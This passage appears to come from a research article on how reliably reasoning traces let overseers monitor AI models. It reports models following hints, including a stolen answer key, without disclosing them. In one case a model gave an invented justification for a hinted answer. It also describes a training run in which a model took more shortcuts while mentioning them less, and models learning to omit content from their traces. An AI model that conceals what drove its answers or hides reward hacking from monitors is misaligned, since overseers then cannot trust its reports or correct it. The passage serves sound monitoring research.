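| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An overseer who reads only answers would miss most mentions of the hint. Of the 7,056 answers that left out the hint, 82% came with a trace that mentioned it. The hint appeared only in the trace in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. Models mentioned the professor in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, but more often mentioned the stolen answer key only in the trace.

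On one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace that the answer was A, then noted that the answer key gave C and switched to C. Its visible answer was just the letter. Many of the omissions Young found were in one-letter answers like this, which give no reasons at all. In a more worrying case, DeepSeek-R1's trace on a medical question supported one option, but the model chose the option in the hint. Its answer defended that choice with a physiological explanation that appeared nowhere in the trace.

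The trace is clearly a better place to look than the answer, but these figures don't show how complete it is. Young searched for words such as "source", "pattern" and "expert", which can easily appear by chance in a trace of more than 4,000 tokens. A trace may also repeat the hint while restating the question, or mention the professor only to disagree with him. But the search also misses paraphrases. Young says he measured mentions, not whether the trace accurately reflects what caused the answer. He also cites his earlier work, in which the choice of classifier changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

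The 11.8% with no mention anywhere is an equally uncertain estimate of silent influence. Some of those responses may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. If a model gets 30% of four-option questions wrong without a hint, and its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, a tenth of its answers will match a misleading hint by coincidence. In 35,000 responses, that would be 3,500 matches, nearly three times the 1,236 in which neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint. Comparing each response with the model's answers to the same question without a hint would show how many of the matches were coincidences.

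### Whether one trace is typical

Even a complete trace that influenced the answer describes only one run. An overseer has to sample other runs to find out whether it is typical, and can't rely on the trace's certainty instead. In Bahuguna's experiments with science questions, traces that ended in an unusual answer were as certain as the rest.

Ri and colleagues resampled traces from partway through. For each request they generated eight traces, cut each one after a fifth of its length and sampled eight responses from that point. If $q$ is the share of refusals after a given opening, their measure of how much the responses differ is

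$$\text{continuation variance}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[4q(1-q)\bigr]$$

The score is 0 when every opening leads to a single outcome and 1 when every opening leads to an even split. All four models scored below 0.2. If every opening had the same split, a score of 0.2 would mean that about 95 of every 100 responses from each opening reached the same outcome.

So the opening of a trace largely determines what follows, but continuation variance leaves out variation between openings, just as single-trace spread leaves out variation between traces. If four of the eight openings always led to refusal and the other four always led to compliance, the continuation variance would be 0 even though the model refused half the time.

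The experiment with the first token suggests that such even splits are unusual. When two traces for the same request begin with the same token, the model's internal activity at that token is identical, so the classifier makes the same prediction for both. Its high scores therefore indicate that refusals depend mostly on the request and less on which trace the model writes. Still, its accuracy was between 76% and 88% when refusals and compliances counted equally, so for a fair number of requests, some traces may end in refusal and others in compliance.

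What the model does after the cut also matters. Ri and colleagues treat thinking off as a trace cut at 0%, which suggests that the model had to answer immediately after the cut instead of resuming its reasoning. If so, low variance means the model has a firm provisional answer at that point, but the rest of the trace could still change it. Kou and colleagues saw this with the word "some", which models often read in its everyday sense early in the trace and literally at the end.

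Traces can also lead to the same outcome but give different reasons for it. The variety scores in earlier sections would not detect this because they covered only final answers. For example, suppose a bank runs a model 20 times on the same loan application. The model declines the loan every time, but its traces give different main reasons.

| Main reason in the trace | Traces |
|---|---|
| Debts too high for the applicant's income | 11 |
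| Job too recent | 5 |
| Missing bank statement | 3 |
| Applicant's neighborhood | 1 |

The entropy is 0 bits for the decisions and 1.60 bits for the reasons. An overseer who reads one trace at random will most likely see one that cites the debts and conclude that the model applies an ordinary lending rule. The overseer has only a 5% chance of seeing the trace about the neighborhood, which may point to unlawful discrimination. An overseer who reads five of the 20 traces has a 75% chance of missing it. If the model gives this reason in 5% of all its traces, there is a 36% chance that a new set of 20 won't include it, and the bank would need 59 traces for a 95% chance of finding it.

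A single trace could also mislead the applicant. Someone told that debt was the problem might pay it off and reapply, only for the model to decline them because of the new job.

Sampling shows how varied the reasons are but not whether any of them affects the decision. To test that, the bank could change the application and run the model again. If the bank removes the debts and about 11 of the next 20 runs approve the loan, the debts were probably a real reason. If the model declines all 20 times and now mostly cites the job, it may have settled on refusal first and found a reason afterwards, or it may have found nothing wrong with the debts and gone on to notice a genuine problem with the job. A stronger test would be to correct the debts, the job history and the missing statement together. If the model still declines, those three reasons can't fully explain its decision.

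### Whether uniform traces help

If reasoning models become more uniform, their traces may too, which could make an overseer's work easier. Suppose an agent writes 10,000 traces during routine work, ten of which precede a harmful action, and the overseer's software flags any that look unusual. If 5% of harmless traces look unusual, the software raises about 500 false alarms to catch the ten. If the harmless traces are more alike and only 0.5% look unusual, it raises about 50.

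The overseer needs a suitable measure of what counts as unusual, because an average can hide a single anomaly. Take 19 identical traces and one at a distance of 1 from all the others. The mean distance over all pairs is 0.1, exactly as it would be if all 20 traces differed slightly, each at a distance of 0.1 from every other. The PLDiv measure that Ba and colleagues propose can separate these cases. In its simplest form, it links all the items by the shortest possible network and computes

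$$\mathrm{PLDiv}=\frac14\sum_e w_e^2$$

where $w_e$ is the length of link $e$. Squaring gives long links more weight, so the set with one outlier scores 0.25 and the set with small differences scores 0.05. Ba and colleagues designed the measure to assess the diversity of datasets, and they tested it on reasoning traces that had been made more alike. It would still not identify harmful traces, since an unusual trace may simply be a creative solution.

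Uniform traces help an overseer only if the traces before harmful actions still differ from the rest. If an agent writes the same reassuring paragraph before every action, an overseer cannot use the traces to tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The mutual information between traces and actions cannot exceed the entropy of the traces, so traces that hardly vary carry hardly any information about what the agent will do. If an agent acts harmfully 10% of the time, an overseer who knows only that rate has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the next action will be harmful, and a trace that never changes removes none of it.

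Uniform traces can also hide what influenced the model's answers. If all 20 loan traces had cited debt, the overseer might reasonably conclude that debt was the model's usual stated reason, but training could have taught the model to cite debt whatever it had responded to. An overseer should want traces that vary when, and only when, the considerations behind the answers vary.

### Training pressure on traces

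Developers can make traces less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts openly less often, but it took more of them without mentioning them. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An overseer who counted only the shortcuts discussed in traces would have thought the model was improving, so overseers also need some check on the behavior itself.

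Ordinary training may also have an effect. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a paper from OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its traces. The paper describes this control, and the ability to reason without a trace, as imperfect proxies for monitorability. From both, it predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. This is less hopeful than OpenAI's position in March.

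AISI reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release model tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

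Training can also make traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of post-training that rewards traces for having high mutual information with the model's own output. This stage uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. It improved monitoring in all three tested models whose traces had become harder to monitor for different reasons, such as training that shortened them. It also improved the prediction of unsafe responses in models with ordinary traces.

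A reward of this kind strengthens the link between trace and output more directly than it encourages honesty about reasons. In principle, a trace containing only "I will decline the loan" would have high mutual information with the decision. That would be enough for an overseer to stop a harmful action in time, but not to tell whether the model had declined because of the applicant's debts or because of the neighborhood.
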